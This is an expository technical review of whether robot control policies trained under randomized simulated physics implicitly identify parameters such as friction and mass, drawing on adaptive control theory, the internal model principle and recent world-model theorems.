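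Margolis and colleagues saw this effect in training. They trained a second network to estimate friction and ground roughness from the robot's motion, using the simulator's true values as targets. Policies that received these estimates walked better than policies that didn't, but friction estimates made from their motion were less accurate. They suggest that the better policies slipped less and so produced less evidence about friction. If so, a probe for friction may score worse on a more skilful policy. The same pattern did not hold for cube size in OpenAI's hand policies, perhaps because a secure grip still reveals how far apart the fingers are.

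### Acting in order to learn

A controller can create the missing evidence by disturbing the system on purpose. Control should be "probing as well as directing", in Åström's words. This is the idea behind dual control, which goes back to the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum.

Åström's example is the system $y(t+1)=y(t)+b\,u(t)+e(t+1)$, where $e$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The controller wants $y$ close to zero and holds a normally distributed belief about $b$, with mean $\hat b$ and variance $P$. A controller that treats its estimate as correct uses $u=-y/\hat b$. Minimizing only the next expected squared error gives the *cautious* command

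$$u=-\frac{\hat b}{\hat b^2+P}\,y ,$$

which is smaller when the controller is less certain. After the command, the variance becomes

$$P'=\frac{\sigma^2P}{\sigma^2+u^2P}.$$

Suppose $\hat b=0.5$ and $P$, $y$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1. The cautious command is $-0.4$, with an expected squared error of 1.8 at the next step, while the command computed as if the estimate were exact is $-2$, with an expected squared error of 5. But the larger command reduces the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.2, and the cautious one only to 0.86. A cautious controller can therefore remain uncertain because its commands are too small to learn much from, which a dual controller avoids by planning more than one step ahead.

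Training a policy on the reward of a whole episode may not produce the same behaviour, although in principle it could. In the oracle bandit of Kuo and colleagues, the reward-trained network gave up reward for information and then used that information inconsistently.

Margolis and colleagues trained policies to probe the ground for a particular property by giving them a bonus for estimating it accurately. With a bonus for friction, the robot learned to drag one foot or swipe it along the ground. The friction error, measured by the training loss, fell from 1.00 without the bonus to 0.47, while the penalty for motor effort rose from 0.34 to 0.87. A bonus for roughness instead cut the roughness error to 0.72 but left the friction error at 0.99.

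They also compared the estimates on real ground with friction values that they measured by dragging a weighted piece of foot material.

| Surface | Measured friction | Estimate, probing policy | Estimate, ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.45 | 1.92 | 2.58 |
| Pavement | 0.89 | 1.35 | 2.42 |
| Gravel | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| Dirt | 0.63 | 0.90 | 2.12 |

The ordinary policy's friction estimates were all far too high. This may be because a foot that grips rules out low friction but not high friction, so an estimator trained on squared error predicts the average of the remaining values. The probing policy's estimates were also too high, but much closer to the true values.

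The experiment shows that a walking robot can learn to probe friction, but not that it will do so just to walk better. Margolis and colleagues wanted accurate friction values as labels for training a camera system, and they note that an ordinary controller usually doesn't need such accurate estimates.

Yu, Wang and colleagues automate the choice of which parameters to investigate. Their method estimates the parameters from recent motion, uses the Fisher information matrix to find which ones can be identified from the data, and rewards the robot for gathering information about them. It also reduces the influence of the remaining parameters on that reward. In simulated and real navigation and manipulation tasks, selecting identifiable parameters improved performance by 35%, and suppressing the others improved it by 22%. Here too, the designers added the information reward to the task reward.

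### Controllers that adapt without learning the parameters

In the cases so far, the parameters missing from a policy's memory were ones it couldn't learn or didn't need. Classical control theory also includes controllers that adapt successfully even when their parameter estimates are wrong, or without estimating parameters at all.

The *self-tuning regulator* repeatedly fits a simple model to recent data and then acts as if the model were correct. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, illustrates it with the system

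$$y(t+1)+a\,y(t)=b\,u(t)+e(t+1)+c\,e(t),$$

where $e$ is again random noise and $c$, now a noise coefficient with a size below 1, carries part of each disturbance over to the next step. The best possible controller cancels everything that is predictable and leaves $y(t+1)=e(t+1)$. Since $e(t)$ then equals $y(t)$, its rule is

$$u(t)=\frac{a-c}{b}\,y(t).$$

The regulator's model is cruder. It assumes that $b=1$ and $c=0$, fits a single number $\hat a$ by least squares, and uses $u=\hat a\,y$. If the true values are $a=-0.5$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0.4$, the estimate settles at $(-0.5-0.4)/0.5=-1.8$, which is badly wrong as an estimate of $a$ but is exactly the gain of the best controller.

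With $u=\hat a\,y$, the model's prediction for the next output is always zero, so its error is the output itself. Least squares stops adjusting $\hat a$ only when that error no longer correlates with the previous output, which means the output contains nothing that the regulator could still predict and cancel. The best gain is the only stable gain that achieves this.

Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, proved the result for linear systems of any order. If the estimates converge, the regulator becomes the one an engineer would have designed knowing the parameters. They call this "somewhat surprising" because the estimates are biased. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, and later proofs needed further assumptions, such as knowing the sign of the motor's effect. Such regulators still worked well in practice. By 1975 they had controlled paper machines and an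 ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

This regulator's memory stores $(a-c)/b$, the combination that the control rule needs. A probe would recover that combination exactly, but testing only for $a$ would make the memory look like a poor record of the physics. The regulator still performs implicit identification in the strict sense of the first section, because its memory carries information about the parameters.

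Other controllers search for a gain that works and never fit a model. Take $\dot x=a\,x+q\,u$, with $a>0$ and even the sign of $q$ unknown. No memoryless rule can stabilize this system for both signs, because at any positive $x$ a positive $q$ calls for a negative command and a negative $q$ for a positive one. In *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, Nussbaum (1983) showed that a smooth controller with memory can do it. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, give an example of this type:

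$$\dot z=x^2,\qquad u=x\,z^2\cos z .$$

The memory $z$ adds up the squared error. As it grows, the gain $z^2\cos z$ swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, until one of them has the right sign and is large enough to drive $x$ to zero. Then $z$ stops growing and the gain stays constant.

If $z$ starts at zero, dividing one equation of motion by the other and integrating gives

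$$x^2=x(0)^2+2az+2q\big[(z^2-2)\sin z+2z\cos z\big],$$

and $z$ comes to rest where the right-hand side first reaches zero. For $a=1$ and $x(0)=1$, that is at about 2.80 if $q=1$ and 6.13 if $q=-1$. A probe could therefore read the sign of $q$ from $z$, although the controller never estimates it. But $z$ doesn't determine the physics in general. With $q=1$, it ends at about 3.01 both for $a=1$ starting from $x(0)=2$ and for $a=1.5$ starting from $x(0)=1$.

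In *The order of any stabilizing regulator is sufficient a priori information* (1985), Mårtensson extended the approach to linear systems about which the designer needs to know only how many memory variables some stabilizing controller would require. In *High-gain adaptive stabilization of multivariable linear systems*, Ilchmann and Logemann likewise describe a controller for a broad class of systems as "not based on identification or estimation algorithms".

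Such searches can produce very large errors before they settle. In Fu and Barmish's simulation of a controller of Mårtensson's type, the error started at 1 and peaked at 300,000. Nussbaum-type controllers are also sensitive to measurement noise, because the square of the noise keeps adding to $z$ and the gain never stops changing.

Fu and Barmish's own design avoids the huge peaks by assuming limits on the possible systems, much as domain randomization does with its ranges. The designer prepares a finite list of controllers such that at least one works for every system within the limits. The design tries the controllers in order, moving to the next whenever the recent output isn't shrinking fast enough, and stays with one after finitely many switches. Its only lasting memory is its position on the list. Yu and colleagues suspected something similar in their 2017 system, where the estimate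 seemed to switch between behaviours the policy already had.

A policy can therefore need memory to adapt to unknown physics without storing the physical parameters themselves. A robot policy that stores a gain or a choice between behaviours could adapt well and still get a low probe score for mass. To learn what such a policy has stored, researchers would also need to probe for the quantities that set its commands, such as how strongly it should respond to an error in the current environment.

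## Does the adaptation hold outside the range of physics seen in training?

A policy with memory may handle every mass and friction in its training range without having learned anything that applies outside it. If it had learned physics in general, it should also cope with new values and new kinds of change, whereas a policy that had only learned to match familiar histories to familiar estimates should fail under those conditions, or its memory should settle on the nearest familiar value.

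The unknown motor shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In the system $x(t+1)=2x(t)+b\,u(t)$, suppose training covers motor strengths $b$ from 1 to 4. One controller works out $b$ from the first step and then uses $u=-2x/b$. Another does the same but replaces any result above 4 with 4. The two behave identically in training, so reward can't favour either. With a motor of $b=8$, the first brings $x$ to zero in one step, while the second gives

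$$x(t+1)=2x(t)-8\cdot\frac{2x(t)}{4}=-2x(t),$$

and the error doubles at every step. At $b=5$, though, the second controller still halves the error each time, and it fails only from $b=6$ upward. Success slightly outside the range is therefore weak evidence of a general rule. The racing quadrotor of Eschmann and colleagues, which stayed stable but flew at the wrong height, could be a case of such a capped estimate.

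With noise, training favours capping the estimate of $b$ at 4. The simulator never draws a higher value, so the belief gives such values zero probability, and observations from a motor with $b=8$ push the belief towards 4. Even a perfectly trained policy would therefore fail this test.

If the policy has learned a general rule, a linear probe fitted to its hidden state on motors with $b$ from 1 to 4 should still work outside that range. At $b=8$ it should read about 8, whereas it would read about 4 if the policy's estimate were capped. The hidden state might also contain the new value in a form that this probe can't read, which a second probe fitted on out-of-range episodes would test. If the second probe succeeds and the robot still fails, the fault lies in the policy's response, not its estimate. The probing studies of hands, walkers and quadrotors in the earlier sections report no such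 test.

Giving the policy the true parameters also separates errors in estimating them from errors in responding to them. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) compared two such policies on a simple simulated system, with parameter values up to 5 in training and up to 10 in testing. One policy received the parameters as extra inputs. The other used them to set some of its network's weights, and it did much better far outside the training range. A policy can therefore respond badly to new values even when it is given them, and the network's design affects how badly.

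### Four ways to leave the training range

A physical parameter can take a value outside its training range, such as a load heavier than any in training, or it can change in the middle of an episode. When it changes mid-episode, the old and new values may both be familiar, but a policy trained on physics that stayed constant within each episode has never had to revise its estimate after a change. The robot hand that lost a joint partway through a trial faced a mid-episode change.

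Familiar values can also occur in an unfamiliar combination, which is almost unavoidable when the simulator randomizes many parameters independently. Setting each of 36 parameters either high or low gives about 69 billion combinations, far more than training can cover. Finally, the real world may contain an effect that the simulator lacks. No simulator parameter then represents that effect, so the memory has no true value to store, and the policy can succeed only if a response it already has happens to work.

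Work on language-model-style networks suggests that the variety of training tasks determines which kind of solution a network learns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports on 480 transformers that had to infer a task from examples in their input. They were trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, with varying similarity between the tasks. Some networks did well on new tasks both inside and outside the training distribution, some only inside it, and some on neither. Training on many tasks was not enough if the tasks were too alike. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise found that networks switched from memorizing to generalizing as the training tasks became more varied. These networks made predictions rather than controlling anything, but a robot policy that relied on a shortcut would show the same pattern as the networks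 that succeeded only inside the distribution.

### Codes for parameters and codes for effects

Xu and colleagues argue that rapid motor adaptation (RMA) is fragile because its encoder computes a code from a chosen list of physical parameters. A heavier load and higher friction can both make the robot harder to accelerate, but the encoder receives them as different inputs, and nothing forces it to give them similar codes. A small change in the robot's motion could then cause a large jump in the code.

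Their own encoder reads the last 50 states and actions and produces a code of three or five numbers. Reward trains it, together with a loss for predicting the next state and a *contrastive* loss. For the codes $z_i$ and $z_j$ of two stretches of motion under the same physics, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\lambda)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\lambda)},$$

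where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, $\lambda$ is a constant, and the sum covers the other stretches in the batch. The loss falls as codes from the same physics become more alike and the others less alike. The training algorithm must know which stretches share the same physics, but not the parameter values.

This loss doesn't directly do what the argument requires, since it also encourages different codes for two environments that have different parameters but produce the same motion. But the encoder's only input is motion, so it must give identical stretches of motion the same code. RMA's adaptation module has the same limitation.

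Xu and colleagues also prove that an upper bound on the reward lost in a new environment grows with the encoder's sensitivity to changes in motion. But lower sensitivity can't fully explain their results. Limiting sensitivity directly made the encoder for a simulated two-legged walker less than half as sensitive as it was with the contrastive loss, but the walker earned less reward under unfamiliar joint damping than with the contrastive loss (4,677 compared with 5,349).

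The tests used four simulated robots. In the "low" and "high" columns, mass is multiplied by 0.5 and 2, or damping by 0.3 and 2.2. In the "drifting" test, the physics changed by up to 10% every 200 steps. In the last test, one motor stopped working after 200 steps, and the score counts only the reward earned after the failure. The figures are average rewards over five training runs.

| Robot and altered property | Method | Low | Normal | High | Drifting | Disabled motor |
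|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | RMA | 3,092 | 3,102 | 563 | 3,089 | 394 |
| | contrastive | 3,154 | 3,434 | 1,349 | 3,294 | 596 |
| Walker, damping | RMA | 4,117 | 4,139 | 4,096 | 4,062 | 292 |
| | contrastive | 5,342 | 5,320 | 5,349 | 5,293 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah, mass | RMA | 7,123 | 9,281 | 5,615 | 9,121 | 2,862 |
| | contrastive | 5,999 | 8,022 | 5,284 | 7,849 | 2,071 |
| Ant, damping | RMA | 1,567 | 1,033 | 666 | 623 | 72 |
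| | contrastive | 4,797 | 4,804 | 4,789 | 3,462 | 1,003 |

Most of the gap between 623 and 3,462 on the Ant is not due to changing physics, because RMA scored only 1,033 on that robot even under normal physics. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite the gap as a sign that RMA copes badly with change. On the other three robots, RMA lost less than 2% of its reward when the physics drifted. RMA also beat their contrastive method throughout on HalfCheetah, a fast runner. Xu and colleagues suspect that their method smooths out the abrupt reactions this robot needs.

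It is also unclear how far some of these tests go beyond the training range. The paper describes the altered property as not randomized in training, but also states that all the networks were trained with ranges that include masses from 0.5 to 2 times normal. The damping values of 0.3 and 2.2 are outside the stated ranges either way.

The Hopper results help to distinguish errors in the policy's estimate of the physics from poor responses to that physics. With double the mass, the policy scored 2,747 when it received a code computed from the true parameters and 563 when it had to estimate the code, so the lower score came from the estimate. With half the mass, it scored only 625 with the code from the true parameters and 3,092 with the estimated code. In Yu and colleagues' cart-pole task, the estimate also outperformed the true parameters outside the training range. An estimate that stays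 near familiar values may help a policy that responds poorly to unfamiliar ones.

None of the randomized parameters represents a disabled motor. The contrastive method handled this fault better than RMA on three robots, but on the Ant a policy trained by domain randomization alone scored 1,533, better than both. Training on one fault may help with others. In *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025), a four-legged robot that had trained either healthy or with a limp front right leg could keep walking when other legs went limp, while a robot controlled by RMA quickly fell in two of three such cases.

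Xu and colleagues also examined how the code represents unfamiliar physics. They trained an encoder with random masses but fixed damping, then varied the damping. On a two-dimensional map, the codes lined up in order of damping. They suggest that the encoder had learned a general "resistance to motion", which both mass and damping increase. If so, the code represents a physical effect rather than a list of constants or a simple shortcut, and it extends to any new property with a familiar effect. They found that this stops working when the new property affects motion much more strongly than the randomized ones did. All of these comparisons took place in simulation, and the method has not yet been tested against a real robot's unmodelled effects.

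### Learning again after deployment

Some recent methods handle new physics by continuing to learn from data gathered under it, rather than relying on the trained policy's memory. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a 19-kilogram two-legged robot carry 15 kilograms or walk on an oily floor. They collected about half an hour of motion data under each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrained the policy inside that model.

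The table gives success rates in simulation, where a success is ten seconds of walking without failure. The narrow training range included loads up to 3 kilograms and friction down to 0.4. The wide range included loads up to 20 kilograms and friction down to 0.05, which covers both test conditions.

| Method | 15 kg load | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, narrow range | 3% | 54% |
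| Domain randomization, wide range | 0% | 0% |
| RMA, wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Policy trained for the estimated parameters | 96% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics model and retraining | 97% | 99% |

The wide-range policy stayed stable by walking on its knees, which Dai, Yang and colleagues counted as failure. They attribute RMA's weaker performance to similar caution. Both conditions lay within RMA's training range, so its result is not a failure to extrapolate. The paper doesn't report results for RMA given the true code, which would show whether its estimates were also wrong. The zero for explicit estimation is easier to explain. The method estimated the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, so the policy trained for a floor with much more grip than the real one.

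On the physical robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil, while the narrow-range policy failed every time. The hardware tests did not include RMA. Retraining also needs a robot that can survive half an hour under the new conditions, and the data must be varied. A dynamics model trained on data from a single policy predicted stable walking for a policy that collapsed immediately. This is the problem of persistent excitation again, so Dai, Yang and colleagues collected their data with 20 different policies.

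*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a related method that learns a code for the hidden conditions from recorded motion, then trains the policy on conditions drawn from that code instead of from ranges set by an engineer. Both methods move the training range to the new physics, so their success doesn't show that a policy can extrapolate.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, leave the network's weights fixed and correct only its estimate. The policy shares a code $q$ with a second network $f$ that predicts the outcome of each action. After the robot acts, the method adjusts $q$ to reduce the prediction error,

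$$q\leftarrow q-\alpha\,\nabla_q\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert f(q,a_t,o_t)-E(o_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation before action $a_t$, $E$ compresses the outcome into a few numbers, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. A recurrent policy has no such check, and if its memory settles on a wrong estimate, nothing compares that estimate with what happened next.

The method helped most with simulated doors that look alike but may open by pushing or pulling, on the left or the right. It opened 97% of them within 20 steps, compared with 68% for a policy that encoded its past attempts in a single pass. The two policies choose actions in the same way, so the difference probably comes from the estimate. On five other tasks, the corrected policy needed only slightly fewer attempts, for example 2.8 instead of 3.4 to pick up a bar with a hidden centre of mass.

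They then divided the range of each hidden property into five segments and trained on the first, third and fifth.

| Task | Attempts, trained segments | Attempts, untrained segments | No adaptation, trained on full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bar | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Push a bar | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Slide a brick | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.4 |

The untrained segments lie between familiar values, so they should be much easier to handle than values outside the training range. The gaps hardly mattered for the brick, whose friction varied, but they removed most of the benefit of adaptation for picking up the bar. A policy that had learned to balance objects in general should not need twice as many attempts when the centre of mass falls in a gap. The test doesn't show whether the code or the policy's response to it failed, because neither had been trained on those segments.

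Ko, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling*, also adjust a code after a failed attempt, then use it to plan the next attempt as a short video. On four tasks with real robot arms, the next attempt succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for a planner that ignored the failure. Linear probes could recover the hidden property from the code. Their simulated tests also used values between those in the training data, but on a much finer grid, with 25 positions for the bar's centre of mass.

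### When the unknown is the wiring

*ActionShift* (Attri, 2026) kept the physics fixed but hid from the policy how its commands move a simulated robot arm. Each output can drive a different axis, act in reverse, be scaled differently or take effect after a delay. These settings are an extreme case of unfamiliar combinations, and the nearest familiar setting is often useless because getting an axis's direction wrong moves the arm the wrong way.

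A policy picked up a cube in every attempt when it received the correct settings and in none when it did not. Attri then trained a network to identify the settings from ordinary motion, as Yu and colleagues had done for physical parameters. On settings absent from the network's training, this approach also never succeeded, and the network identified the direction of an axis no better than chance. A recurrent version succeeded in none of 200 attempts on one test and two of 200 on another.

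This failure comes from the estimate, because the same policy works when given the true settings. Ordinary motion did provide some evidence about the settings, since a Bayesian filter with a list of nine candidates succeeded in 93% of attempts using that motion alone. But choosing from a short list requires far less evidence than working out every setting from scratch. When Attri gave the filter only the possible kinds of setting, it succeeded in 46% of attempts at the same task, even with test movements, and its success rate collapsed on new combinations. Adding the gripper's finger positions as evidence raised the 46% to 72%.

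Delay caused the opposite kind of failure, in which the policy had information about the delay but had never learned to account for it. When commands took effect two to four steps late, even the policy that was given all the settings picked up the cube in only 2.7% of attempts. A policy trained with random delays, which also received its last four commands, reached 53%.

### Policies trained on very many bodies

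The strongest positive results come from policies trained on many different robots. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer with a long memory on about 100,000 generated bodies. It averaged 0.96 on ten unfamiliar robots, close to the 0.99 of policies trained specifically for each one. A version that received a description of the robot's body but could remember only 64 steps scored 0.78. On a two-legged robot without ankles, that version scored 0.07, while the long-memory policy scored 0.87. Several seconds of experience apparently helped more than the description.

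When Liu and colleagues doubled the width of the randomization, the policy stayed upright longer if it first had a few seconds to adapt. They also changed real robots in ways that training had not included. A four-legged robot with one knee locked tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. A robot with its lower legs removed stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely and move forward. A two-legged robot fell on its first trial but walked stably on its third, when it still had its memory of the earlier trials.

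Liu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations. Some of the changes may also be closer to the training conditions than they look. Training varied the joint limits and the strength of the motor control widely, so a locked knee may resemble a joint with very little travel. The missing lower legs are harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues didn't probe the policy's memory in these trials, so the new behaviour could come from an estimate of the altered body or from trying familiar gaits until one worked.

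Other studies suggest that wide training helps largely by leaving fewer robots outside the range. In *H-Zero* (2025), policies trained on more varied humanoids did better on unfamiliar ones. Narrow randomization of a single robot produced training motions that had little in common with those of two unfamiliar robots, but the motions began to overlap when the randomization was wider. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025), Bohlinger and Peters trained one policy on up to 10 million variations of 50 legged robots and transferred it to unfamiliar real ones. Its network uses each robot's structure, so the policy has less to infer from motion.

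*OmniAct* (2026), which trained one policy across a large number of robot bodies, draws the same distinction. Training on more bodies improved results on unfamiliar simulated robots, and giving the policy a diagram of the robot's joints added only a little. The diagram appeared to help much more on a real robot that was further from the training set. Training variety seems to have prepared the policy for bodies similar to those in training, while the real robot benefited from information the policy had not inferred.

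## Is this a case of the internal model principle?

Control theory has a theorem linking robustness to internal models. The classic reference is *The internal model principle of control theory*, by Francis and Wonham (1976). Trained robot policies only partly meet the theorem's conditions. If they met them fully, we could predict what the policies' memories must contain.

The principle separates the *plant*, the system under control, from the *exosystem*, the outside process that generates the disturbances the controller should cancel and the references it should track. Francis and Wonham had proved the principle for linear systems a year earlier, in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. If a controller drives the error to zero even when the plant's parameters change slightly, it must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback loop must contain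 a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. A controller that regulates several quantities needs several copies.

### A constant push

The simplest case is a quantity $x$ that should stay at zero while a constant push $d$, which the controller can't measure, drives it away:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)+u(t)+d,\qquad d=0.3.$$

The memoryless rule $u=-0.5\,x$ gives $x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+0.3$, which settles at $x=0.6$. There the control input is exactly $-0.3$, which cancels the constant disturbance, but the rule produces this input only because an error remains. A higher gain makes the error smaller without removing it.

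Now add one number of memory, $z$:

$$u(t)=-0.5\,x(t)-z(t),\qquad z(t+1)=z(t)+0.1\,x(t).$$

The memory $z$ keeps changing as long as there is an error, so the system can come to rest only at $x=0$, where $z=0.3$. With $d=0.7$, it would come to rest at $z=0.7$. At rest, the memory equals the unknown constant $d$, much as a policy's hidden state may encode information about a payload.

No controller can do this without such a memory. To keep $x$ at zero, it must keep applying $-d$ while the error is zero. A zero error is the same for every $d$, so the controller must get the value of $-d$ from memory, and the memory must keep its value without further input. The memory therefore follows $z(t+1)=z(t)$, which has the same form as the equation of the push, $d(t+1)=d(t)$, and is the "copy" in the principle.

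A disturbance that oscillates at a known frequency $\omega$ follows $d(t+1)=2\cos(\omega)\,d(t)-d(t-1)$, so a controller must store two numbers to reproduce it. In an example from the lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a system must follow a sine wave while an unknown constant force acts on it, so a robust controller needs memory for both the sine wave and the constant force. The engineer builds the equations into the controller, and feedback adjusts the stored values to match the size and timing of the particular disturbance.

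The condition about small changes in the plant matters because an engineer who knew the plant exactly could sometimes do without the copy. For example, a constant command of $u=0.5$ holds $x$ at 1 in the system $x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$ with $b=1$. But if $b$ is really 1.1, $x$ settles at 1.1. The controller $u=z$ with $z(t+1)=z(t)+0.1\,(1-x(t))$ brings $x$ to exactly 1 for every $b$ between 0 and 5.

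### Signals from outside and the robot's own physics

The principle requires a copy of the exosystem, not of the plant. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that engineers use knowledge of the plant to stabilize the loop, but the necessity result doesn't concern that knowledge. The robot studies looked for the plant's parameters, such as mass, friction and motor strength.

One way to bridge this gap is to treat a parameter as a constant outside signal, which works when the parameter's effect is *added* to the motion. An extra weight on a hovering drone, for example, pulls it down with a constant force, like $d$. Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor did not settle at a lower height when they rested a tool on it. If the height error vanished completely, something in the control loop must have held a constant. The principle explains this result more directly than it explains the other robot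 results.

The connection fails when the parameter *multiplies* the command. In the system $x(t+1)=2x(t)+b\,u(t)$, the right command at $x=0$ is zero whatever the motor strength $b$, so the controller has nothing to remember. The memoryless rule $u=-\tfrac43x$ drives $x$ to zero for every $b$ from 1 to 2. Memory became necessary only when the range of $b$ was wide or its sign was unknown, and the internal model principle covers only small parameter changes. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect a policy's memory to contain an estimate of motor strength.

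Wonham proved more general versions of the principle, one for abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) and one using only sets and functions in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018). *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) examines a similar setting, where the plant may depend on the environment's state in any way, so $b$ could count as an environment that never changes. But the memoryless rule for $b$ from 1 to 2 shows that the conclusion can't hold for every such environment. The 1976 result relies on definitions of feedback and observability, and $b$ has no observable effect once $x$ and the command are both zero. The 2025 paper also calls one of the standard assumptions "rather difficult to motivate".

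A copy of an outside signal can still carry information about the plant as a by-product. In the system that had to stay at 1, the memory settles at $z=0.5/b$, so a probe could recover $b$ exactly. But the memory holds the command that keeps $x$ in place, so if a constant push $d$ also acts, the memory settles at $(0.5-d)/b$. That value is 0.5 both for $b=1$ with no push and for $b=0.5$ with a push of 0.25. A probe couldn't tell these two cases apart, and the controller doesn't need to distinguish them to keep $x$ at 1.

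The copy doesn't even have to be in a hidden state. Eliminating $z$ from the controller for the constant push gives

$$u(t)=u(t-1)-0.5\,x(t)+0.4\,x(t-1),$$

which a network without recurrence can compute if its inputs include its last command and the two latest readings. Many robot policies do receive their last command. A probe of the hidden state alone could miss an internal model of this kind.

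### Exact regulation and average reward

The principle applies to controllers whose error goes to exactly zero. Domain randomization rewards average performance, and an approximate copy performs nearly as well on average as an exact one. If the memory for the constant push leaks slightly, following $z(t+1)=0.99\,z(t)+0.1\,x(t)$, the error settles at about 0.029 instead of zero, which is still 95% less than the memoryless rule's 0.6. A reward that depends on the squared error would be nearly the same for the leaky memory as for the perfect one. If the pushes in training were tiny, the reward for either would be only slightly higher than for the memoryless rule.

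The principle is also a theorem about every controller that meets its conditions, whereas the robot studies report what training happened to produce. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that leaves a small error, so whether such a policy's memory encodes the payload can neither confirm nor refute it. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find a controller that meets the conditions. Engineers use the principle to design controllers. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) divides that work into two steps, building the model into the controller and then stabilizing the loop. In implicit system identification, any model in the policy comes from training instead of being built in by an engineer.

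### Robust agents and causal models

Two recent theorems go further and imply that a capable agent must have learned how its environment works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision after observing part of its environment. The environment is a network of variables that influence one another. A researcher can alter any variable, with certainty or with some probability, and tells the agent about the change.

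Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, then for almost all environments of this kind, one can recover the whole causal network behind its reward, including the probabilities, from its decisions. If the decisions are only nearly the best, the recovered network is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the lost reward when that loss is small.

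The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a robot that earns 1 for a careful gait on a slippery floor or a fast gait on a dry one, and nothing otherwise. The floor is naturally slippery with probability $p$. The researcher announces that she will oil it with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone, so the probability of a slippery floor is

$$q+(1-q)\,p .$$

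The best gait changes when this reaches one half. If the robot switches at $q=0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. A robot that chooses correctly for every $q$ therefore encodes $p$ in its choices. The full proof recovers the rest of the network in the same way, using mixtures of changes.

This looks close to domain randomization. Richens and Everitt say their framework can describe changes in how a system responds to actions, and they cite work by Peng and colleagues as an example. But the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes ordinary robot control. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to do well after changes to every variable in the environment, while a simulator randomizes only selected variables over limited ranges.

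The theorem assumes that the agent is told about the change. Richens and Everitt point out that it also covers an agent that does well without being told, because that agent could receive the information and ignore it. But a robot that has to discover the friction under its feet loses some reward while doing so, and the theorem is informative only if that loss is small.

Another difference is that the theorem concerns knowledge of how the environment works in general, which a trained network stores in its weights, while implicit system identification concerns the friction in the current episode, which the network has to keep in memory.

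### General agents and their goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent observes the full state, follows a deterministic policy and can pursue goals made up of sequences of up to $n$ subgoals. For every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

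Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P=0.3$, $n=101$ and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the limit rises to 0.092.

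The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose stepping on a certain tile makes a robot slip with probability 0.3. The robot must step on it ten times, and it first chooses one of two goals, slipping at most $r$ times or slipping more than $r$ times. For $r=2$, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success, but for $r=3$, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More steps would narrow the range.

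Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one. They also tested a version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

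*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Reacher, a simulated arm. Across networks of different sizes, the agents that earned more reward had more accurate extractable models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The agents trained on only four goals. This is evidence that an agent can acquire a usable model by learning to reach goals, but it doesn't show that randomized physics has the same effect.

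A domain-randomized policy doesn't meet the condition of full observation, because it can't observe the friction or mass. Adding these parameters to the state doesn't help, because they would still be hidden. The agent could also no longer reach every state from every other, since no action turns a floor with friction 0.3 into one with friction 0.9.

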